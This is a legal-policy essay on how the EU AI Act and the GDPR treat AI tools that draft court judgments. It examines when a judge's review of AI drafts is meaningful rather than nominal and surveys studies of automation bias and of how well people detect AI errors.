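Under paragraphs 70 and 71 of the draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by writing in the manual that a judge must approve every draft. Classification depends on the intended purpose, and a tool for drafting judgments has the same purpose whether or not a judge reads the drafts. The European Commission treats human oversight as something the provider of a high-risk system must make possible, so oversight can't exempt the system from the high-risk category.

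If a judge's involvement were enough to keep a tool out of the high-risk category, point 8(a) would cover very little, because almost every court tool is used in a process that ends with a judge signing the judgment. Few providers would then have to build the features that help judges review drafts properly.

Human involvement can still be evidence of what the tool does. If the judge always completes her draft before the tool runs, that helps show that the tool only improves finished work. But the provider has to prove the tool's limited role, and an instruction to "review all outputs" is no evidence of it. The CCBE reached the same conclusion about a system that reads the submissions and exhibits and drafts a decision for the judge to review and approve.

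### Tools for parties and their lawyers

Paragraph 416 excludes AI systems intended for parties and their legal representatives, because these users do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. A tool that researches limitation periods and drafts the defence for the builder's lawyer therefore falls outside point 8(a), even though it interprets the law and applies it to the facts, much as the judge's tool does.

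The CCBE had taken the same position eight months earlier, even for a lawyer who unknowingly presents a court with sources invented by a research tool. Its main argument, based on the Act's wording, is that the lawyer is not working for the court. It adds that the filter would exempt such tools anyway, because they perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. This second argument looks weak under the Commission's narrow reading, since drafting a complaint involves evaluating a specific case, but the CCBE doesn't need it if the first argument holds.

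The fact that their output ends up in court is therefore not a good enough reason to treat all lawyers' tools as high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Harvey, an AI platform for lawyers, are automatically high-risk because of what someone could do with them. It answers that the actual use matters, and that a user who puts such a product to a high-risk use may take on a provider's duties.

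A law firm's use of AI for ordinary advice and advocacy is not high-risk under point 8(a). But using the same product to screen job applicants could be high-risk under the employment point in Annex III, and so could using it to draft an award when a partner sits as an arbitrator. A firm that classifies the product once, rather than for each use, will probably misclassify some uses.

### One research product for courts and law firms

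Suppose a company sells one research product to both courts and law firms. The product reads the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply. Its intended purpose includes every context the provider has in mind, so intending it for courts makes it high-risk. The law firms would also get the Article 14 features, unless the company made a separate version for them.

It is less clear whether the firms would also take on the deployer duties in Article 26. The article applies to deployers of high-risk systems, so a firm might have to assign trained overseers to this product but not to a similar one from a competitor. The wording allows this reading, although it would be odd for a firm's duties to depend on who the supplier's other customers are.

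The company could instead sell only to law firms and exclude judicial use. Under paragraph 12, an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The European Commission expects the limits to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the company's materials. A judge's testimonial on the sales page could undo the exclusion, and so might a slogan such as "for every legal professional". This is probably the most realistic way for a lawyer's research tool to become high-risk, and it can happen even if no court has used the product.

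### A judge using a general chatbot

Suppose the court has no drafting tool, and the judge pastes the flooring file into a general chatbot and asks for a judgment. Whether the chatbot is high-risk depends first on how its provider presents it. If the provider describes it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The chatbot would then be high-risk, and its provider would have to meet Article 14. Providers can surely foresee by now that some judges will ask chatbots for drafts, so on this reading many general products could be high-risk unless their providers set clear limits.

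If the provider has set such limits, the court may be responsible instead, because Article 25 gives the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. DLA Piper says that the user of a general-purpose tool, rather than its provider, defines the intended purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the use intended by the provider, but Article 25 can lead to the same result.

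One judge probably doesn't change a system's purpose with one prompt. A court more plausibly does so if it gives all its judges accounts and a standard prompt for drafting judgments. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question. If the court became the provider, it would have duties it could hardly perform, such as documenting the design of a system it didn't build. The court would do better to forbid this use or buy a tool made for drafting judgments. The judge could still ask the chatbot to correct the grammar of a judgment she had written herself, since the Commission treats language editing as exempt, if it is covered at all.

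### An agent built from exempt steps

An agent could prepare the flooring judgment in steps that each seem harmless. It extracts the parties' names, sorts the claim by type, searches for case law, summarises the results and assembles the text. The provider might argue that nearly every step is outside point 8(a) or exempt.

Under paragraph 75, the European Commission treats components that jointly influence an individual decision as a single system, and it expressly includes agents. An exemption for one step therefore does not apply if the combined result is a draft judgment.

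A step keeps its exemption only if it is separable and doesn't structure or feed the output that influences the decision. The same chronology tool is therefore outside point 8(a) if it sends its timeline to the judge, but part of a high-risk system if it sends it to a drafting agent. The agent's provider then has to deal with a wrong delivery date at the step where the error enters the process. This seems right, but it then looks stranger that the same wrong date would trigger none of these duties on a timeline the judge reads herself.

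The question is harder when no single company sells the whole chain. A court might buy a transcription tool, a search engine and a text editor from three companies, and a member of staff might connect them through a general agent. None of the companies intended the combined system. Arguably, the court has developed that system and put it into service under its own name, which would make the court the provider.

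### Is the line between judges and lawyers in the right place?

The argument for stricter rules on judges' tools starts from judges' public power. A judgment binds the parties and the state can enforce it, whereas a brief is only a request to the court. A hidden bias in a judge's tool can affect every case on her list, and the parties can't choose another judge to avoid it. Lawyers are supposed to take sides, but judges are supposed to be independent, and a software company whose design choices steer judgments has some influence over the court.

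The opposing lawyer and the court also have good reason to distrust a brief. The CCBE makes a similar point about reports by party-appointed experts, which the opposing lawyer will examine and the court will treat with its usual scepticism. Wolters Kluwer considers paragraph 416 sensible because the high-risk rules concern adjudication rather than advocacy.

The argument against the line is that the same error can reach a judgment through a lawyer's brief. Suppose the builder's lawyer uses a research tool that generates a fictitious decision on limitation periods, and he cites it in the defence. The customer in a small-claims case may have no lawyer, so nobody on the other side looks the decision up. The judge, who has forty drafts to get through, uses a drafting tool that analyses the parties' submissions. It may include the fictitious decision in the draft with a working link to the page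 of the defence that cites it, so the draft appears to have a source. Article 14 applies to the judge's drafting tool but not to the lawyer's research tool, where the error began.

The CCBE's answers are hard to reconcile on this point. It gives invented citations as a reason to treat a court's research tool as high-risk, but not as a reason to treat a lawyer's tool the same way. It also describes two parties to an arbitration who let an AI system decide their dispute and then ask the arbitrators to turn the result into an enforceable award. The CCBE would not treat this system as high-risk, because the arbitrators don't use it themselves and often know little about how parties reach a settlement. An AI system could therefore in effect decide a case, and the result could be enforced in many countries, without Article 14 applying. Both parties did agree to the process, though, unlike a defendant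 in court.

Paragraph 416's reading of the Act is convincing, because a lawyer who acts for a client is not acting on behalf of the court in any ordinary sense. Whether the distinction is good policy depends on how well other people check what lawyers file. Those checks are probably adequate in a commercial case with two well-funded legal teams, and much weaker where one party has no lawyer or doesn't appear.

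Extending the high-risk rules to all lawyers' tools would be too broad, since much legal work never involves a court. A narrower category for tools that generate court filings would fit the problem better. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III through a delegated act if they meet the Act's conditions, so adding this category would not necessarily require a new law.

### Which duties still apply to lawyers' tools?

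Lawyers' tools are still subject to the parts of the Act that don't depend on high-risk status. The bans apply to them, and the company behind the underlying language model has duties under the rules for general-purpose models. The AI literacy duty in Article 4 applies to both the provider and the law firm. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that this duty covers employees and others who act on the organisation's behalf, which should include a freelance lawyer who uses the firm's tool.

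Article 50 adds transparency duties that apply to a client chatbot on a law firm's website. Providers of tools that generate text must also mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. For certain tools on the market before 2 August 2026, the marking duty began on 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that this delay did not cover systems that interact directly with people.

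None of these duties requires the builder's lawyer to read the defence before he files it. A machine-readable mark may help the court detect that software generated a paragraph, but someone still has to look up the decision cited in it. The lawyer's professional duties determine whether he must do so.

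## When is human review meaningful and when is it only nominal?

Human review is meaningful if the reviewer can assess the output independently and has the power to change the result. It is nominal if she approves the output but lacks the means or the motive to change it. A judge formally reviews a draft by signing it, whether she studies the file first or signs it unread. Courts and regulators first had to distinguish the two kinds of review under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine takes alone, so the obvious defence for a company accused of breaking the rule is that a person was involved.

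### Article 22 and the "token gesture"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice treated this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

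Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by paying someone to click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their guidelines on automated decisions, known as WP251 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in the Dutch data protection authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, 2025). The reviewer must consider all the relevant data. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Uber and Ola cases, explains that the reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision.

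A judge has authority and competence almost by definition, so the difficult part of the WP251 test for a court is whether the judge considered the data.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the judgment as OQ. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to an administrative court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

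The CJEU held in December 2023 that calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22, reading the term "decision" broadly. The article applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The automated processing was not in dispute, and the effects were significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. According to the German court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was poor.

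The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would not have to explain it to OQ, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't have the information. The Court therefore held that such scoring is prohibited unless an exception applies and the safeguards are in place.

The SCHUFA ruling doesn't settle how carefully a bank employee must review an application, because the Court treated the earlier step of producing the score as the decision. If a court's judges adopt nearly every draft judgment, a losing party could similarly argue that the draft was the real decision. The comparison is imperfect, because SCHUFA's score predicted a person's behaviour from personal data, which a draft judgment about a badly laid floor mostly doesn't do. The judge, unlike the bank, also has the file and must give reasons.

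A high adoption rate is also weak evidence by itself of how carefully judges review drafts. Suppose 97 of every 100 drafts are right. A judge who checks all of them carefully will sign 97 unchanged, and a judge who checks none will sign 100. Their adoption rates differ by only three percentage points because the two judges treat only the three bad drafts differently.

### Uber and Ola: a symbolic act

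Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal directly examined what human reviewers did. On 4 April 2023, it ruled in three cases that London drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to get information about the algorithms that affected their work. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but the court confined this right to decisions that fall under Article 22. The drivers' right to an explanation therefore depended on whether a person had really taken part in the decisions.

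In one case, Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that software flagged suspicious behaviour, such as repeated cancellations within a short time, and that a specialised team in Kraków then investigated. Two team members had to agree before an account was deactivated. The first-instance court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

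The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) sets out several of the court's reasons. Uber's privacy statement described the deactivation of users identified as fraudsters as an automated decision, and its messages to drivers were general and mentioned no specific conduct. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, adds that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and didn't hear their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

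BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three of the four drivers in that case won. In the Ola case, the drivers had asked about ride allocation, their "earning profile" and a score for the probability of fraud. The court granted most of the requests across the three cases. The companies had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight, and couldn't use trade secrets to withhold everything. In the Ola ruling, the court wanted the information to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision.

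The two courts heard much the same account of two employees in Kraków but reached opposite conclusions. The appeal court wanted evidence of what the employees did, and Uber should have had it because it ran the process. A court president who says that judges review every draft would have the same problem if the only record were a list of signatures.

Metikoš criticises the narrow reading of the right to information. Under this ruling, the person affected has no right to an explanation if a human formally takes the decision, even when an algorithm was crucial to it. Article 86 of the AI Act, adopted later, fills part of that gap for systems listed in Annex III.

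Uber's treatment of drivers also led to the second-largest GDPR fine so far. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined the company €824,990,000 over automated deactivations, after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in certain deactivations for suspected fraud or low ratings. The events date from 2020 to 2022, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026). Uber will appeal and says its policies now include human review. The fine shows how expensive it can be to have no reviewer, but it is less useful for deciding when a reviewer is only nominal, because the authority found that no one had reviewed those deactivations.

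### What regulators expect of a reviewer

The AP's final guidance, published in July 2025, covers people, technology, design, process and governance, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice. The March consultation draft is helpful mainly for its examples. In one, an algorithm flags an unusually large amount as possible fraud, and a human assessor sees that someone misplaced a comma. In another, an algorithm rates a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the assessor notices that he had a dentist's appointment.

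In both examples, the assessor uses something that the algorithm lacked or couldn't interpret. The AP warns that if assessors cannot consider additional information, the decision may still count as solely automated. The small-claims judge faces this problem if the tool drafts from structured case data and she sees only the same data. She can check the draft's logic but not whether the data are right. To check the data, she needs the invoice and the emails, and perhaps a joint phone call with the customer and the builder.

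Two more of the AP's examples concern pressure on the reviewer. In one, an assessor interviews a job applicant and doubts his leadership qualities, but an algorithm has already given him a nine. She starts to doubt herself because a number looks more precise than an impression. In the other, a company that assesses insurance claims instructs its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Even if these assessors have all the information and skill they need, their review would be compromised.

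The AP doesn't intend its questions as a checklist, and it cautions that a well-organised review can distract from a decision that nobody should make this way. It has also asked for evidence of review in practice. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), a letter to the Dutch state secretary for taxation, concerns automated tools that select tax returns and benefit applications. According to a summary by the tax administration, the Belastingdienst, one of the AP's concerns was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet show that it did, and Uber lost its case on much the same point.

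Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and the government can add detail through regulations. But the Act also makes the test less important, because it permits most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, such as letting people contest the outcome and have a person review it. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

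In November 2025 the Commission also proposed rewording Article 22, replacing the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which they are allowed. The new text would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The proposal is in a separate package from the AI Act amendments of July 2026, and the current Article 22 applies unless the Parliament and the Council adopt the change. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so courts would still have to decide when human review is only nominal.

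The AI Act sets its own standard for review in the filter's condition on tools that compare finished decisions with earlier ones. Such a tool must not be meant to replace or influence the human assessment "without proper human review". The European Commission reads "proper" as "meaningful and comprehensive" in paragraph 102 of its draft guidelines. Suppose the judge has written her own judgment in the flooring case, and a tool flags that she awarded €600 more than is usual in similar cases. Before deciding whether to lower the sum, she has to weigh the tool's result together with everything that went into her original assessment. The tool also has to give her information about the discrepancy as well as flag it.

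Paragraph 102 interprets an exemption, not Article 14. But if a tool that is exempt because of its limited role still requires comprehensive review, a glance at the output is probably not enough for a tool that writes the whole judgment.

### Control and blame

Legal tests focus on what an organisation can arrange or prove, while *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) starts with the person overseeing the system. The paper takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and argues that oversight is effective only if the overseer meets four conditions.

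The first is causal power, which means she can influence the system and its effects. A judge has it if her correction reaches the parties, but not if the software has already sent the judgment. She also needs epistemic access, a suitable understanding of the situation, including the tool's likely faults and the consequences of intervening or not. The third condition is self-control, the ability to act on her own decisions, which exhaustion or stress can undermine. Finally, she needs fitting intentions. A judge who only wants to clear her list may meet the other three conditions without trying to find mistakes.

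Sterz and colleagues connect the first three conditions to moral responsibility. They hold that an overseer is effective exactly when she is morally responsible for what happens and has fitting intentions. This claim is demanding, and it leaves open how much access or self-control is enough. A judge can also meet all four conditions and still fail to notice that the delivery date is wrong. But the account explains why it is unfair to hold a nominal reviewer responsible, since she may lack the control that would justify it.

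*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that the human operator of a complex system can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of its cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after the airspeed sensors iced over, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Much of the blame went to the pilots, although automation had helped create the situation they failed to handle.

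A small-claims judge could end up in the same position. If she signs a draft that cites an invented precedent, the provider can point to its instruction to check every citation, and the court president can point to her signature. Neither has to explain who decided that she should review forty drafts in a day. But a judge who had a free afternoon and signed without reading is not a crumple zone, because she had control and deserves the blame. A judge can also refuse to sign, which is harder for a junior clerk on a temporary contract.

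### A test with two judges

The law and the theory suggest six things to ask about in a reviewer's situation: authority, competence, information, time, independence and incentives. Authority and competence come from the WP251 guidelines. Information corresponds to the AP's "all relevant factors" and to epistemic access. The AP lists workload among its process factors, and a shortage of time can also weaken self-control. The job applicant with a score of nine illustrates the need for independence, and the insurance assessors illustrate the effect of incentives.

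Suppose a tool gives two judges the same draft in the flooring case. One judge has 4 minutes per file and the other has 40. These figures are hypothetical.

| Condition | Question | Judge with 4 minutes | Judge with 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Can she examine the evidence, including facts the tool never received? | The file is available, but she gets no further than the draft | She reads the defence, the invoice and the emails |
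| Competence | Does she know the law and the tool's typical errors? | Yes | Yes |
| Time | Can she complete the checks this draft needs? | No | Probably |
| Authority | Can she change or reject the draft? | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | Can she reach a view of her own? | Hardly, as she has read only the draft | Yes, especially if she reads the file first |
| Incentive | Can she correct an error without a penalty? | Each correction puts her further behind | Her schedule allows for corrections |

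The first judge meets the conditions of competence and authority, which are the easiest to confirm from an organisation chart. Suppose the draft gives the wrong delivery date. In four minutes she can read the draft, check that the order matches the claim and perhaps open one citation, but none of these steps would reveal the error. The second judge can compare the date with the invoice, find the mismatch and work out whether the customer still sued in time.

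The first judge's review is nominal, even if she is conscientious. Her authority can't make up for her lack of time, because she has no reason to use it against an error she hasn't seen. If any condition is missing altogether, the others can't make up for it. Independence and incentive are harder to judge, since nearly every reviewer feels some inclination to accept the draft and some pressure to get through the case list.

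Forty minutes doesn't guarantee meaningful review either. The second judge might open the draft first and spend the remaining time looking for evidence that supports it. Her court might publish a monthly ranking of judges by the number of cases they close. And four minutes may be plenty for an undisputed claim with a single invoice. A court should therefore set the review time according to the checks each type of case requires. At 40 minutes a file, a list of 40 files would take a judge more than three eight-hour days, so some of the time the tool saves on drafting would have to go into review.

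Drafting software can hide how rushed a judge was. Judges rushed small claims long before such software existed, so one could object that the test holds AI to a standard that courts have never met. But a judge with four minutes used to write only a few lines, and the losing party could see how little thought had gone into them. With a drafting tool, she can issue several pages of orderly reasons in the same time.

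### Where the GDPR and Article 14 differ

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person took a real part in a particular decision, so the answer can differ between two files processed by the same software. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether the provider built the product so that people can oversee it effectively. That answer does not depend on which judge uses the tool.

A decision can therefore fail one test while the product passes the other. The tool may link every finding to the file and make corrections easy, as Article 14(4) would require, but a judge with only four minutes for review doesn't have time to use those features. Her judgment might then count as solely automated even though the product complies. Conversely, a tool with no source links or edit function could breach Article 14 even if the judge reworks every case from the file and makes her own decisions.

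Meaningful human involvement normally takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, subject to the SCHUFA ruling on scores that effectively determine the outcome. Article 14 of the AI Act still applies to a judgment-drafting tool even when a person reviews its output.

The GDPR and the AI Act also protect and bind different people. Article 22 of the GDPR protects only natural persons, so the builder can't rely on it if he trades through a company. It binds whoever controls the data processing, here the court, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act binds the software provider. The GDPR bars ordinary data protection authorities from supervising courts when they act judicially, so a customer who suspects that nobody read her case would probably have to raise it on appeal, or with a special body inside the judiciary if her country has one.

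National law can go further than either rule. Biber recounts a case about an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools, in which an Italian administrative court held in 2019 that automation may play only a "merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in administrative decisions. This standard depends on how much the person contributes relative to the machine, so a largely automated decision with a small but genuine human contribution could satisfy Article 22 and still fail the Italian test.

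## How well do people catch an AI system's errors?

The judge with 40 minutes per file has everything she needs to find the wrong delivery date in the flooring draft, but she may still miss it. Her *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs she identifies as wrong. Fewer people ask how often she changes a correct draft and makes it wrong, but a court needs both figures to know whether her review improves its judgments.

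### Why a mostly correct system is hard to check

Psychologists studied this problem decades ago in process plants and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens when engineers automate most of a process and leave the operator to watch for faults. It cites vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down figures without taking them in. A box marked "citations checked" probably wouldn't solve it either, because a reviewer can tick it without checking the citations carefully.

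Reading a draft is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply to a judge. But the rarity of errors still matters. If 3 drafts in 100 are wrong, a judge who reads forty drafts a day meets about one bad draft a day, and her checks of the rest find nothing. People seem to check harder after they have seen a tool fail. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students. Students who had repeatedly encountered fabricated citations reported an average verification score of 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who had never seen one. These self-reported scores don't establish a cause, but they suggest that a better tool may give its users fewer reminders to check it.

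Bainbridge also worried that operators who no longer run a process by hand would lose the ability to do it, which they need most when something goes wrong. She suspected that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had learned before automation, which their successors would not have. A judge who has never written a small-claims judgment from scratch would be in the same position as those successors. Bainbridge also saw "an impossible task" in monitoring a computer that was installed because it decides better than the operator, since the operator can hardly tell when it decides badly.

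Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed. They found that complacency, or insufficient monitoring, occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they would for a judge with a long case list. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, such as missing a problem the system didn't flag, and errors of commission, such as following bad advice. Experts are prone to both complacency and automation bias. Practice alone doesn't overcome complacency. Automation bias can't be prevented by training or instructions, so Article 14's requirement that overseers remain aware of it may not be enough. Adding a second reviewer may not prevent it either, because teams also show the bias.

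The first answer a person sees can also anchor their judgment. In a review of research on sentencing, Englich describes how even defence lawyers recommend a sentence closer to the prosecutor's demand, apparently without noticing its influence. Legal expertise doesn't reduce the effect. An AI draft that awards €1,800 could influence a judge in the same way before she has opened the file.

### Accepting wrong output

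In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues simulated a criminal court with 150 people in Spain, nearly all without legal experience. Each participant judged three defendants from witness testimony, with help from a fictitious AI system that rated the probability of guilt. The system was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third, where it contradicted the testimony. One group saw the AI's rating before giving their own judgment, and the other saw it afterward.

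On the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing its rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first. On the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of those who saw its rating first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone. Seeing the AI's rating first therefore made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

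When participants had to confirm or modify the AI's wrong rating, only 25 of the 150 ended up agreeing with it. But only 58 gave the right answer, and the other 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt that the testimony didn't support. A judge might likewise sense a problem in the flooring draft and reduce the award without finding the wrong date. Judging the case before seeing the AI's rating gave little lasting protection. Accuracy in that group fell to 43.2% once they saw the wrong rating, not significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group.

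Professionals did no better at catching discrimination, a subtler kind of error. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a generic AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, but not bias by nationality.

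These professionals rejected almost half of the advice, but they did not reject bad advice more often than good advice, as a reviewer must. EU Policy Lab (2025), a service of the Commission, which proposed Article 14, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Still, bias is harder to spot than a wrong date, because one rejected applicant looks much the same whether the system is fair or not.

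In a trial summarised in AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), law students, not lawyers, completed six legal tasks with a retrieval-based legal tool, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Work done with o1-preview had deeper analysis but contained new hallucinations. Work done with the legal tool contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. The students failed to remove the hallucinations that remained in the finished work, but calculating a detection rate would also require the number they did remove.

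Experienced lawyers can also miss an AI system's errors, at least at first. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes language models that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which included drafting a judgment. Even the jury initially thought the drafts were formally correct and legally valid, but the models had often cited provisions that did not exist or applied real ones to irrelevant points. A judge with four minutes per file would have time for little more than a first impression.

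### Rejecting output that was right

The best evidence on working judges comes from an older kind of tool, the algorithms many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. The judge receives a score or a recommendation. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, finds that judges frequently override the recommendations, and it finds no evidence of over-reliance. In Virginia, the recommendations lost influence over time. The review also describes the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, in which judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time but had error rates that did not differ significantly from those of judges without them.

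Overriding an algorithm can be a good or a bad decision. *Man and machine* also covers a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances, while the weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. A policy brief from ZEW (2023), the institute where Walter works, says that judges commonly overrule algorithms in ways that harm defendants. It cites research suggesting that following the algorithms' recommendations would have reduced imprisonment considerably without loss to public safety. *Man and machine*, however, reports that in the published version of that research, following them would have slightly increased reoffending.

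Judges may not be as sceptical of draft judgments as they are of risk scores. A risk score is one input among several, and ignoring it takes no effort. A draft comes with reasons and is nearly the document the judge has to issue, so a judge who rejects it has to write another. I would find the American results more reassuring if the judges had faced that extra work.

### Doing worse than the person or the AI alone

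A person reviewing an AI's work can do better than she would unaided and still produce a worse result than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. It collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of the results could be compared with the AI working alone. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

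| Person with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the person and the AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one experiment on telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, people working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With the same set-up for classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

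*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a trial in which doctors also gained little from access to a model that outperformed them. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

These averages cover very different tasks, few of which resemble checking a finished judgment. The agents that carried out the 2026 analysis may also have misread some studies, and the human audits of their work were small. But in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision, as the judge does.

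Law students can do worse with AI than they did alone. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial in which about 100 students revised their own legal memos with AI as the last task. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* adds that they had 20 minutes and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weaker memos often improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. Part of this may be chance, because an unusually good first score tends to be followed by a lower one, and no group revised without AI. However, an earlier trial with GPT-4 had a similar result. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz's *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the least skilled students gained most where the model helped at all.

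The Minnesota trial also provides some evidence against the worry about lost skills. Students who had used AI to summarise the law did better on the next task, when nobody had AI. But the trial covered only a short series of tasks, and Bainbridge was concerned about skills going unused for years.

### A trial with 1,559 judges

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment with judges and generative AI, which randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first group received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in its use, the second received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the third received only the general course. JudgeGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, searches a collection of Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites the retrieved passages in footnotes.

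Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing improved slightly on an AI-based measure that two Pakistani lawyers helped validate. The specific training also led judges to use the tool more for improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to verify.

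The trial gives no sign that the extra speed led to a large increase in bad judgments. It provides much less evidence about how often judges caught the tool's mistakes, and Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) notes that the researchers reported no hallucination rates. Appeals are only a rough measure of such mistakes. To calculate a detection rate, researchers would have to give judges drafts with known errors and count how many the judges found.

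### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion from this kind of evidence. He examined 41 policies and argues that they assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial systems without fixing them, create a false sense of security, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility.

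If a lawyers' association complains that the small-claims tool often gets limitation periods wrong, the provider can answer that a judge reviews every draft. That review also makes the judge what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for the system's error if a judgment turns out wrong.

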